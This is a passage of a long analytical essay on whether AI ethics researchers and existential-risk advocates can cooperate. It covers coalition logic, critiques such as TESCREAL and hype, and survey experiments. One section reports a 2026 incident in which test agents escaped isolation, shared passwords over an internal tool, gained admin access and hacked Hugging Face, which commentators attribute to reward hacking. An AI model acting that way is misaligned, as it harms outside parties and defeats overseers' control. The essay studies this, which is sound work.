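Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: whether a researcher studies present AI systems or much more advanced ones, whether she cares about immediate or distant effects, how certain a problem must be before she works on it, and whether she prioritizes extreme harms. Each question has many possible answers between its two ends. A person who asks whether today's biased algorithms could make inequality irreversible is studying the distant effects of present systems, and so fits neither label.

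This helps an advocate looking for allies, because two people who seem to be in opposite camps may differ on only one of the four questions. It can also prevent pointless arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Their actual disagreement was about whether anyone could do important and useful work on the problem now.

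Prunkl and Whittlestone want researchers to state their assumptions openly and debate them, whereas Stix and Maas want to set the debate aside when action is urgent. Allies can follow both recommendations if they state their disagreements at the outset and then act without waiting to resolve them. Stating a disagreement takes a few minutes and makes later surprises less likely.

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) goes further and proposes replacing the old factions with two new ones: people who develop AI for the benefit of society, and people who develop it for its intellectual interest. Baum thought that researchers concerned about near-term AI and those concerned about long-term AI could both join the first group and cooperate in three ways.

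Members of the AI ethics community could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. They could also do technical research that applies to any kind of AI system. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper about preventing accidents, is an example, and its lead author, Dario Amodei, said that people from both factions had praised it. Finally, the community could support policies that bring technical experts into government, where their knowledge would still be useful when AI became more advanced.

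Baum also considered laws worded broadly enough to survive changes in technology, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". That rule is vague in the way Stix and Maas warn against, because a company could claim to obey it whatever it built.

A more serious difficulty is that Baum's plan includes a priority shift. He recommends promoting concern about present harms partly because some researchers who come to share it may then start thinking about future generations, which "increases the size of the long-term societalist faction." He calls this a win for both sides, but if researchers move from present harms to long-term risk, the people who work on present harms lose colleagues. An AI ethics researcher who read the passage could reasonably suspect that the offer of an alliance was a first step toward recruiting her. An advocate can't plan for an ally to change her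 priorities and still say that he is leaving them alone, though he can be pleased if she does change her mind.

Most of these offers have come from people who worked at institutes that deal with threats to humanity as a whole: Matthijs Maas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Carina Prunkl at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Baum at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives the view of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit on the AI ethics side that investigates automated decision-making. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to make human-level AI its sole focus. It works on present and near-future problems, and it objects that superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models urgently need governing. An advocate would know from the start what such a group would and wouldn't support.

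### Company power as a common cause

Some existential-risk advocates want a broader alliance based on opposition to the power of AI companies. They argue that both kinds of harm arise because a few firms make decisions that affect everybody and answer to almost nobody. On this view, it hardly matters whether AI is a stochastic parrot or close to superintelligence. If it is a stochastic parrot, companies are using the promise of superintelligence to excuse the damage done by their unreliable products. If it is close to superintelligence, they are risking everyone's lives. Either way, the remedy is to restrain the companies through measures such as competition law, copyright suits, liability and controls on computing power.

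There is some reason to expect this message to work. Sociologists have suggested that a frame covering more problems can attract more groups if people see a plausible connection between the problems, and company power is one such connection. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found that protesters' own views matched a movement's frame more closely when it blamed a specific person or organisation than when it blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. Frames about everyday life also matched protesters' views more closely than abstract or technical ones. A message that blames OpenAI has a more specific target than one that blames misalignment. Still, people who have already joined a protest may respond differently from researchers deciding whether to sign a letter.

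Company power explains less than proponents of this diagnosis claim. A welfare office that wrongly cuts off people's benefits may have written its own software or bought it from a small firm. The usual argument for extinction risk begins with the technical problem of specifying what people want from a machine, which a public laboratory with excellent oversight would also face. The remedies can also conflict. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce its power, but might add competitors to a race that existential-risk advocates want to slow.

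Proponents of this alliance also say that the distinction between existential and other harms matters much less once people recognise their common source. Accepting this would require both communities to understand the problem in a new way, which is frame transformation. A more modest version avoids that change, because the two groups can agree that AI companies need outside control without agreeing that company power is the root of every harm. Existential-risk advocates may still have to show that they are willing to confront the companies, since the heads of three leading ones signed the extinction statement.

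### Can present harms grow into existential ones?

According to the continuity argument, the two communities should cooperate because present harms can develop into existential ones. Stix and Maas describe two ways this might happen. Present problems could leave society more turbulent and less able to deal with advanced AI, or the harms themselves could grow as better AI makes surveillance, job losses and military uses more disruptive.

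They also cite ARCHES, a 2020 research agenda in which Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued that an AI system might threaten humanity without matching human intelligence. Critch and Krueger call a technology "prepotent" if it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it after deployment. If systems well below human level could be prepotent, today's AI is closer to dangerous AI than many people assume.

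Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote one of the studies of the academic literature, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one. In the second kind, many smaller disruptions wear down political and economic institutions until society collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

Whether the continuity argument works depends partly on how one interprets the failures of existing systems. Stix and Maas ask whether these failures are small-scale versions of the problems that advanced AI would cause or whether that conclusion goes too far, and they leave the question open. For example, suppose a hiring program favours men because past managers did. One person might conclude that the machine learned something other than what its owner wanted, and that a more capable machine might do the same with worse results. Another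 might conclude that the employer bought a bad product, and see no evidence in the case that machines will seize power.

Even if the argument is right, it applies to only some present harms. Mass surveillance and disinformation could plausibly weaken a country's ability to govern advanced AI, but an unfair prison sentence can ruin a life without doing so. Baum says racial bias in criminal justice may have little long-term effect compared with transformative AI. He finds it ironic that the principle of equality leads some people to oppose racial bias and others to ignore it in favour of future generations. An alliance based only on continuity would therefore leave out some of the people whom AI ethics researchers most want to protect.

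The argument is more useful inside the existential-risk community than outside it. An advocate can use it to explain to colleagues or donors why a law against covert surveillance deserves some of their time. It doesn't show that such a law is the best way to prevent a catastrophe, so it can't establish how much time the law deserves. It may offend an AI ethics researcher, because it treats discrimination as important for what it might lead to. Some critics also say it equivocates between two meanings of "risk".

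### A worked example

An invented example shows how two groups can both gain without changing their rankings. Suppose ethics advocates and existential-risk advocates score each of three measures by how much it would advance their own aims. A score of 0 means no effect, and a negative score means harm.

| Measure | Ethics advocates | Existential-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | +4 | +3 |
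| Disclosure of training data | +3 | 0 |
| Licensing of the largest training runs | −1 | +5 |
| All three together | +6 | +8 |

If neither group can pass a law alone, both do better with all three measures than with none, even though neither has changed its scores. The totals don't show that existential-risk advocates gain more, because each group uses its own scale.

The package combines two kinds of cooperation. Both groups want audits, so they can campaign for them together without agreeing on the reasons, which is called an incompletely theorised agreement. The other two measures involve a trade. Ethics advocates accept a licensing law that they mildly dislike, and in return existential-risk advocates help to pass a disclosure law that they don't care about. Political scientists call this logrolling. The trade is worth +2 to ethics advocates and +5 to existential-risk advocates.

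Ethics advocates should judge the trade by the +2 it adds rather than the total of +6, since they could have campaigned for audits without the trade. If they scored licensing at −4 because they expected it to protect the largest companies from competition, the whole package would still be worth +3, but they should refuse the trade because audits alone would be worth +4.

The order in which the measures pass also matters, because either group could abandon the other once the measures it wants have passed. If audits and disclosure come first, ethics advocates already have 7 points and would lose one by helping with licensing. If audits and licensing come first, existential-risk advocates have 8 points and gain nothing from disclosure. The two groups can reduce this risk by putting disclosure and licensing in the same bill, or by making clear that they expect to need each other again.

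Now suppose the legislature has time for only one measure. Ethics advocates would choose audits, and existential-risk advocates would choose licensing. They might still settle on audits, which both prefer to nothing, but existential-risk advocates would get 3 points instead of the 5 they would get from licensing. If existential-risk advocates could pass licensing without help, they would have a reason to do so even though it would leave ethics advocates worse off. The strategy therefore works best when legislators can pass several measures, and it offers much less when the two groups are competing to pass only one.

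Two groups that each lack a majority can pass a combined bill if enough members of both accept the whole package. People who favour an alliance sometimes imagine a council in which 30% of members care mainly about present harms and another 30% mainly about extinction. This example assumes that every member of both groups will vote for the combined bill. Real legislators have other loyalties, and few of them rank either kind of AI harm first.

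### Where the two sides' demands agree

Independent audits are the clearest example of a policy both communities support, since the pause letter and the FAccT statement of 2023 both favoured auditing. But an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know whom a system affects and how its owners use it, while one looking for deception or help with building weapons needs extensive access to the model. The two groups may therefore agree that audits are needed but disagree about which tests to require. A law could require both kinds, but funding only one would create conflict between the allies.

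Both communities also want companies to be liable for the harm their AI systems do, but for different reasons. Ethics advocates want compensation for injured people, who often can't see how a system reached its decision and so struggle to prove it was at fault. Existential-risk advocates want the threat of a lawsuit to make developers more careful. They see liability as only part of the answer, because no court could compensate anyone after human extinction.

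Incident reporting, which would require companies to tell a regulator when their systems fail, should also appeal to both sides. Stix and Maas note that publicised failures have already changed policy, as when critics forced attention to discriminatory algorithms in British visa decisions. The hard part is deciding what counts as an incident. Existential-risk advocates would want reports of a model that tried to escape its restrictions in a laboratory, even if nobody got hurt, while ethics advocates would want reports of a system that wrongs thousands of people in ways that seem minor one at a time. A rule that covered only deaths or large financial losses would miss both, so both groups have reason to support a broad definition.

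Stix and Maas point to years of joint effort on military AI by activists, lawyers and institutions with both near-term and long-term concerns, including the Future of Life Institute. This cooperation is better evidence for their proposal than the historical cases, because the partners had different reasons for wanting the same rules.

### Where they clash

The two communities often disagree about open model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. Many existential-risk advocates oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models, because a company can't recall them and users can remove the safeguards. Many AI ethics researchers are more worried that closed models leave a few companies in control and stop outsiders from examining the technology. Views also vary within each community, so an advocate should ask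 what a possible ally thinks before assuming a conflict.

The two communities may disagree about secrecy. An existential-risk advocate may want to keep some test results confidential, for instance if they show how to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model. "Stochastic Parrots" called for companies to disclose their training data and model designs. A law could give accredited auditors confidential access while the public saw only a summary. That would suit people who want an independent check of the model, but it would disappoint artists who want to know whether a company took their work, or journalists who want to investigate for themselves. The two groups might do better to demand both publication of training data and limits on the release of detailed weapons tests.

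Licensing is perhaps the hardest of these disputes. It would require developers to get a regulator's permission before training a very large model. Existential-risk advocates like this because the regulator could stop a dangerous system before it existed. But large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than universities or small firms, and may help write the rules, so critics of corporate power could end up supporting a law that protects the companies they criticise.

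Legislators could reduce this effect by applying the rule only to the most expensive training runs, charging fees proportional to a company's size, and barring regulators from taking jobs with the firms they license. Without changing her priorities, an ethics advocate might then score licensing at −1 instead of −4, which would make the trade in the worked example acceptable to her.

### Is funding work on present harms a way of buying sympathy?

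Existential-risk organisations have richer donors than most AI ethics groups, so they could show goodwill by funding work on present harms. Some effective altruists object because they doubt that a grant for AI ethics research would do more good than the same money spent on malaria nets or on preventing extinction directly. If they are right, the main reason for the grant is to make its recipients more sympathetic to laws to reduce existential risk.

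AI ethics researchers have reasons to be wary of funding from existential-risk donors. A group that depends on such a donor may hesitate to criticise the donor's other projects. It may also shift its priorities towards subjects that interest the donor.

The objection is much weaker when the donor values the work for its own sake. A tool that lets outside auditors examine a model without stealing it would help people look for both discrimination and deception. An existential-risk donor could pay for it even if every AI ethics researcher remained hostile. An open exchange of support is also defensible, because nobody is deceived if both sides say what they are doing. Political parties in a coalition routinely vote for each other's measures.

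A grant is objectionable when the donor hides its reasons or attaches conditions. AI ethics researchers have good grounds to refuse a grant if the donor would be unwilling to publish the real reason for it, or would stop the money if the recipient attacked the donor in public.

Kind words cost less than grants, but alone they achieve little, and they are dishonest when the speaker doesn't believe them. Some effective altruists also fear that a large alliance would discourage its members from saying things their allies find strange, such as that AI might kill everyone within a decade. That is a real drawback for a community whose main message already sounds strange to many people. It is smaller when the alliance covers a single bill, because members need to agree only on the bill's contents.

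## Why do many people in AI ethics decline the offer?

An AI ethics researcher can support independent audits and still refuse to campaign for them alongside people who fear extinction from AI. Critics object to what those people say about the technology, who funds them, where their ideas come from, and how little they offer the people AI has already hurt. Most of these critics were attacking the existential-risk community's arguments and influence rather than discussing any particular alliance, so reading their objections as reasons to refuse one is partly inference.

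### Does fear of extinction help to sell AI?

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that language models produce fluent text without understanding it and cannot reason. They compare the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer any question with a stock phrase. Companies nevertheless offer these models as a remedy for shortages of teachers, health care and legal aid. On this view, warnings about extinction are free advertising for a product that doesn't work well, because an official who believes a machine could destroy humanity will easily believe it can teach a class.

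Hanna and Bender also call much of the evidence for AI's power "junk science". Microsoft researchers claimed to find intelligence in GPT-4's output. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but nobody outside the company can check this because it won't describe the data. "AI doomers" then cite these papers as evidence of danger, and so repeat the companies' claims.

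Bender objects even to the term "artificial intelligence". In a 2025 podcast reported by GeekWire, she said it "sells the tech as more than it is", because it makes software that transcribes a recording sound as though it could do much more. The publisher of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* says they flatly reject the idea that AI will take over the world, and describes such fears as symptoms of corporate hype.

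Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that companies might gain from talk of extinction. A hypothetical danger costs them less to address than biased products, lost jobs or rising energy use. Calo predicted that action against extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Such talk also makes AI sound too important to ignore, so businesses worry about falling behind and American politicians worry about losing to China. He knows many of the people who signed the extinction statement and thinks most of them are sincere, so his argument does not require a conspiracy.

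Calo grants that the signatories may believe what they say. A reader made a good point in a comment under the essay: a world that stopped developing AI would also avoid the present harms on Calo's list. A six-month pause or a licensing law would also cost AI companies far more than a series of workshops. Calo's prediction therefore fits the extinction statement, which made no specific demands, but not the pause letter.

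The claim that these systems can't do much has also become harder to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They got out by finding previously unknown software flaws, according to a summary by Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research quoted in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). Comparing such models to a Magic 8 Ball understates what they can do, whether or not they understood what they were doing.

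But a company can oversell a powerful product too, and the complaint about evidence still holds. Outsiders know about the break-in mainly from four accounts, two of them from OpenAI. An existential-risk advocate who accepts a company's description of its own model should expect an AI ethics researcher to ask who checked it.

### Who decides what counts as a risk?

AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that effective altruism and longtermism have received outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. One of its examples is a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of effective altruism. In 2022 the programme placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's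 work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence, and cite Politico's reporting on the wider spread of effective altruist staff and money in politics.

People who decline also explain why the fear of extinction might appeal to the powerful. Everyone opposes extinction, so a politician can campaign against it without seeming to take a side. On policing or wages, she would have to choose between groups of voters. Companies can also worry about extinction without threatening their profits. If they keep control of their machines, they keep their profits, and if they lose control and everyone dies, profits no longer matter.

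The Katz example is evidence of access, but Loi and colleagues don't show that Katz changed any of Heinrich's decisions or that Schumer chose Heinrich because of Katz. They also report that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research, a figure they took from a 2023 LessWrong post. They give no matching figure for AI ethics, so readers can't tell how lopsided the funding is.

The argument about profits is more clearly flawed, because a company can lose control of its systems without killing anyone. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI faced inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

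The objection doesn't depend on these details, though. Even if every adviser a foundation placed in Washington gave excellent advice, a wealthy donor would have had considerable say in which risks they discussed, and a migrant whom border software had wrongly flagged would have had none. AI ethics groups also rely on foundations that nobody elected, which weakens the charge against existential-risk donors in particular but still leaves the migrant without a say.

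### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics object to the ideas behind the existential-risk community as well as to its money. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term "TESCREAL" for a group of overlapping ideologies. The term covers several movements whose members hope technology will transform human beings (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism), the online rationalist community around LessWrong, and effective altruism and longtermism.

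In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres ask why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, human-like abilities. They trace the values behind that goal to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, and they argue that eugenicists' attitudes on race, class, sex and disability remain widespread among the people trying to build AGI. They say that, as a result, these people make systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while using words such as "safety" to avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead, because engineers can write safety protocols for a tool if they know what it is for.

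Their argument covers people who fear AGI as well as people who look forward to it. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, part of a series that Torres curated, traces AI's "boosters" and "doomers" to the same ideologies. An executive who promises utopia and a researcher who predicts extinction may both think superhuman AI will be the most important invention in history. Someone who accepts this account would see an alliance with those who fear AGI as strengthening one wing of a movement she opposes as a whole.

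The usual reply is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were leading eugenicists, yet AI ethics researchers rightly use correlation to detect discrimination. The argument that a capable machine might resist correction is likewise sound or unsound regardless of what its first proponents thought about race.

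This answers only the historical part of the critique. If contempt for marginalised people is common among AGI developers today, a possible ally has good reason to stay away. But a history of ideas can't show how common such contempt is, and the term "TESCREAL" covers people with very different views. Many researchers who worry about extinction have never been longtermists. Still, a disabled researcher doesn't need survey data to decide whom to share a platform with.

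Existential-risk advocates and critics of AGI also agree on more than either group tends to admit. An advocate who wants laboratories to stop building ever more general systems would welcome Gebru and Torres's advice to stick to defined tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a less ideological reason, which is that researchers can't agree on what AGI is. The two groups' histories make it harder to act on this agreement. Some effective altruists accept that safety researchers worked closely with the companies that built today's general-purpose models, and to an AI ethics researcher, the people now asking for her help contributed to the problem.

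### What would people already harmed get in return?

A campaign to prevent extinction gains credibility when a civil-rights group or a union of content moderators joins it, because it no longer looks like the concern of a few technologists. It is less clear what the civil-rights group gains. If legislators drop a bill's discrimination provisions and pass the rest, the group will have let existential-risk advocates use its members' suffering to win a law that does nothing for those members.

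AI ethics researchers have some reason to expect this. The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" but left out the exploited workers whom Gebru and her coauthors wanted to discuss. Gebru told Time that many people want to imagine "the machine is sentient and that there are no humans involved". Her institute studies the poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, on whom AI companies depend.

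Some of these workers make AI safer for everyone else. Hanna and Bender point out that companies pay gig workers and contractors to label disturbing material so that a model learns not to produce it. The work is repetitive and often traumatic. When existential-risk advocates praise a model's safeguards but say nothing about the people who labelled its training data, they confirm the suspicion that they value safety mainly for people other than these workers.

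The best reply is that the two sides can write the exchange into a single bill, as in the worked example of the three measures, so that neither can take what it wants and leave. Refusing is also risky, since a union that stays out of the campaign may still get a law that ignores its members. But a single bill protects both groups only if each has enough votes to block it. If existential-risk advocates have more money and better access to legislators, they may be able to drop their partner late in the negotiations, and the partner would know that from the start.

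### AlgorithmWatch's intermediate position

Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, accept more of the existential-risk case than Hanna and Bender do. They write that future people matter and that society should prepare for long-term risks from AI, and they are willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods. But they object to longtermism's way of comparing harms, which they think makes real dialogue impossible.

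That way of comparing harms relies on expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 trillion people could live in the future, and that a research project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. The project would save 100 million lives in expectation. A programme that was certain to save a million people today would look a hundred times less valuable. Even if the longtermist accepted that this probability was a hundred times too high, the project would still look as valuable as the programme.

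Loi and colleagues make two objections to this calculation. The first is that nobody can measure the probability. We know how often a coin lands heads because people have tossed many coins, but a survey about human-level AI collects only personal judgements about something that has never happened. The second is that the calculation can't account for human rights. If it is wrong to violate someone's dignity, no benefit to other people, however large, makes it right.

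They conclude that the two perspectives could in theory inform each other, but that one of them "is designed to override the other". This is a serious problem for an alliance, because an ally who reasons this way will put future interests ahead of present ones whenever they conflict. It does not justify refusing every joint campaign, since two groups can both gain from a package of measures even if they evaluate those measures differently.

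The argument also applies to fewer people than Loi and colleagues suggest. For someone who ignores future generations but thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people now alive, the risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The 1% estimate may be wrong, but anyone who believes it can justify their concern without counting trillions of unborn people.

Their charge of technological determinism also fits some of their examples better than others. They object that people treat AGI as inevitable, when society could decide whether to build it. That is a fair criticism of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said his company knew how to build it. But they also cite, as a pessimistic example, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on existential risk. In it, he demanded that AI development be shut down, which would make little sense if he thought nobody could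 stop it.

The paper's argument about democracy is its most useful part for a possible partner. Loi and colleagues describe a path to catastrophe in which human rights violations weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against existential threats. They think this path is about as plausible as misaligned AI and that longtermists neglect it, though they admit that demonstrating the neglect would take more research. Their argument resembles the continuity argument, but here an AI ethics organisation uses it to ask for money to be allocated differently.

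Cooperation might begin with AlgorithmWatch's projects. The organization develops methods for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and it tested language models during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. The models' safeguards against election misinformation often missed regional candidates. An existential-risk advocate who wants evidence that companies' safeguards fail could use that finding without asking AlgorithmWatch to sign anything about extinction.

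### Does the hostility run one way?

Many existential-risk advocates believe they are the victims of this dispute. People on effective altruist forums say they can easily name AI ethics researchers who ridicule the fear of extinction, but can hardly think of a safety researcher who ridicules work on bias. Häggström had the same impression, and the few confrontational academic papers came mostly from the ethics side.

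The same forum discussions contain evidence against this view. Some participants describe AI ethicists as technically ignorant and hungry for funding and status. One participant who works with both communities warned that a few committed safety researchers would always see work on justice and bias as a trivial waste of time. AI ethics researchers tend to publish their criticism on Twitter and in magazines, where its targets see it, while much of the contempt for AI ethicists appears on forums that few of them read.

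AI ethics researchers also have different complaints, which are less about insults than about money, jobs and influence. Calo noted that investors had rewarded technology companies for laying off members of their privacy, security and ethics teams, and AlgorithmWatch complains that existential-risk organisations get more money and better access to politicians. Companies ordered the layoffs, so it would be unfair to blame existential-risk advocates for them. But someone who has lost her job and then sees new money go to research on superhuman AI may not be persuaded by assurances that safety researchers have always been polite about her.

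The advocates are therefore probably right that most of the *public* attacks come from AI ethics, although nobody has counted them outside academic papers. But they are wrong to conclude that people in AI ethics have no grievance.

### How AI ethics writers interpreted the break-ins of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in could have ended the argument about hype, since OpenAI's agents did something that existential-risk researchers had long warned about. Instead, AI ethics writers mostly saw it as a case of corporate negligence. The fullest version of this view is by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, who used OpenAI's own disclosures to put together a timeline:

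| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. Nobody shut it down. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. About 1,200 agents were using an internal tool as a message board to share passwords and methods of attack. Staff advised that the test need not stop. |
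| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed that someone had gained administrator-level access to the tool. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests. |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 20–29 July | OpenAI confirmed on the 20th that its models were involved. It shut down the research models on the 23rd, stopped training and inference on the 25th, and found one model still running on the 29th. |

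Nguyen and colleagues argue that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" help OpenAI's lawyers. If investigators begin by asking why a model behaved as it did, the company can say that nobody could have predicted it. Asking first who saw the alerts and decided to continue would give investigators an ordinary case about a company that failed to take precautions.

Earlier reporting supports them. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the company could release the models on time.

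Other critics objected to how OpenAI announced the break-in. Gebru called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", because OpenAI had presented an intrusion into another company's computers as a partnership with that company. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told the Los Angeles Times that even the most sophisticated agent sits dormant until a human gives it an objective (*OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, 2026).

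Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the phrase "loss of human control". In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she blamed "faulty reward functions" in an AI that was doing what OpenAI had directed it to do. A reward function scores how well a model has done. Existential-risk researchers would recognise her diagnosis, because their own argument starts from a machine that pursues a badly specified goal. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute gave much the same explanation in their terms when he said that the model "wanted to do well on an exam" and found that hacking was the easiest way.

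Some of the critics went too far. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that the agents were not "hacking" and had followed a logical path that OpenAI had failed to block. But the agents used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems, which is hacking by any ordinary definition. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI did stop them once it tried to, but its repairs on 5 and 6 July did not prevent the attack that began on 10 July, and after it stopped training and inference, it took four more days to find the last running model. Its managers were negligent, and they also didn't know what their systems could do.

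In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) combines the two interpretations. He calls the break-in a foreseeable failure of governance because OpenAI chose the test and the objective and decided which safeguards to leave off. He also says that researchers had warned for years that AI might carry out such attacks, and that policymakers had treated the danger as a future problem.

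Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute expressed a version of this combined view from the existential-risk side, using a comparison that Gebru could also have made. He likened OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container. Nobody would admire the chemical, he said, and people would demand transparency and accountability.

The two communities also proposed similar remedies. Chowdhury called for independent testing, Branch for legally enforceable standards, and Wildeford for the government to be able to see what companies are building. They may differ over the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would make companies create a single point from which they could shut their AI down. A switch makes sense to someone who fears a machine that nobody can stop. According to Nguyen and colleagues' timeline, however, staff saw warnings for weeks and chose not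 to stop the tests, so a switch would have helped only if the law had also specified when to use it.

### Which objections could a better message answer?

Existential-risk advocates can do more about the objection to hype than about the other objections. They could write that OpenAI's staff saw warnings for weeks and kept testing, and that the law should have required the staff to stop. This message names a company and its decisions, makes no claim about superhuman minds, and relies on facts that both communities accept. It won't satisfy people who think any concern about extinction is marketing, but they could support the demand without sharing the concern.

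AI safety advocates can only partly answer the objection about funding. A campaign can publish a list of its donors and say who wrote its demands, which is better than leaving a journalist to find out. But to give affected people a say in what counts as a risk, the campaign would have to let them help decide its demands, and existential-risk donors may not want to fund a campaign they don't control.

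Better wording does even less to address the criticism that a coalition gives the AI ethics community little in return. Promising to care about content moderators takes no effort, so people in AI ethics have no reason to believe the promise. They would have more reason if the existential-risk organisation first had its lobbyists spend some of their time on a labour bill that did nothing to prevent extinction.

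An advocate responding to the TESCREAL critique can say so if he isn't a longtermist, and shouldn't deny it if he is. Either way, he can plainly condemn eugenics. But Gebru and Torres object to a movement and its goals, which one member's disclaimer doesn't change. A sincere longtermist can't resolve AlgorithmWatch's objection to expected-value reasoning either, because he can't promise to rank present harms equally with extinction. He can agree with his partner in advance on what each group will do if legislators split the bill, which at least limits the damage his ranking could do to the partner.

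Some AI ethics researchers will still decline after hearing all this. An advocate who has promised to leave their priorities alone should accept that answer, because pressing further would mean trying to change their view of the existential-risk movement, which is a much larger request than asking them to support a bill.

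## Does warning about extinction draw attention away from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Their advice assumes that less talk of extinction would mean more action on discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. When researchers tested part of this assumption on the public, it did not hold. The evidence about money is thin and mostly dates from 2023. The evidence about governments is mixed, and the case that most favours critics of extinction warnings is a British institute that dropped bias from its remit.

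### What headlines about extinction do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

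Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing several possible effects, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June.

If warnings about extinction distracted individual readers from present harms, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of those harms. The table shows the change compared with the control group. The adjusted P-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

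| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

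Six of the seven ratings went up, though only one rise was statistically significant. The other rating fell by 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance. The fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The June result has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so it is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 among Americans. But only the May experiment included Britons, so we can't tell from the June experiment whether the fall was real for them.

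Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though one is human extinction. Perhaps they didn't take the extinction statements literally, or perhaps a ten-point scale can't show how much worse extinction is than other very bad outcomes.

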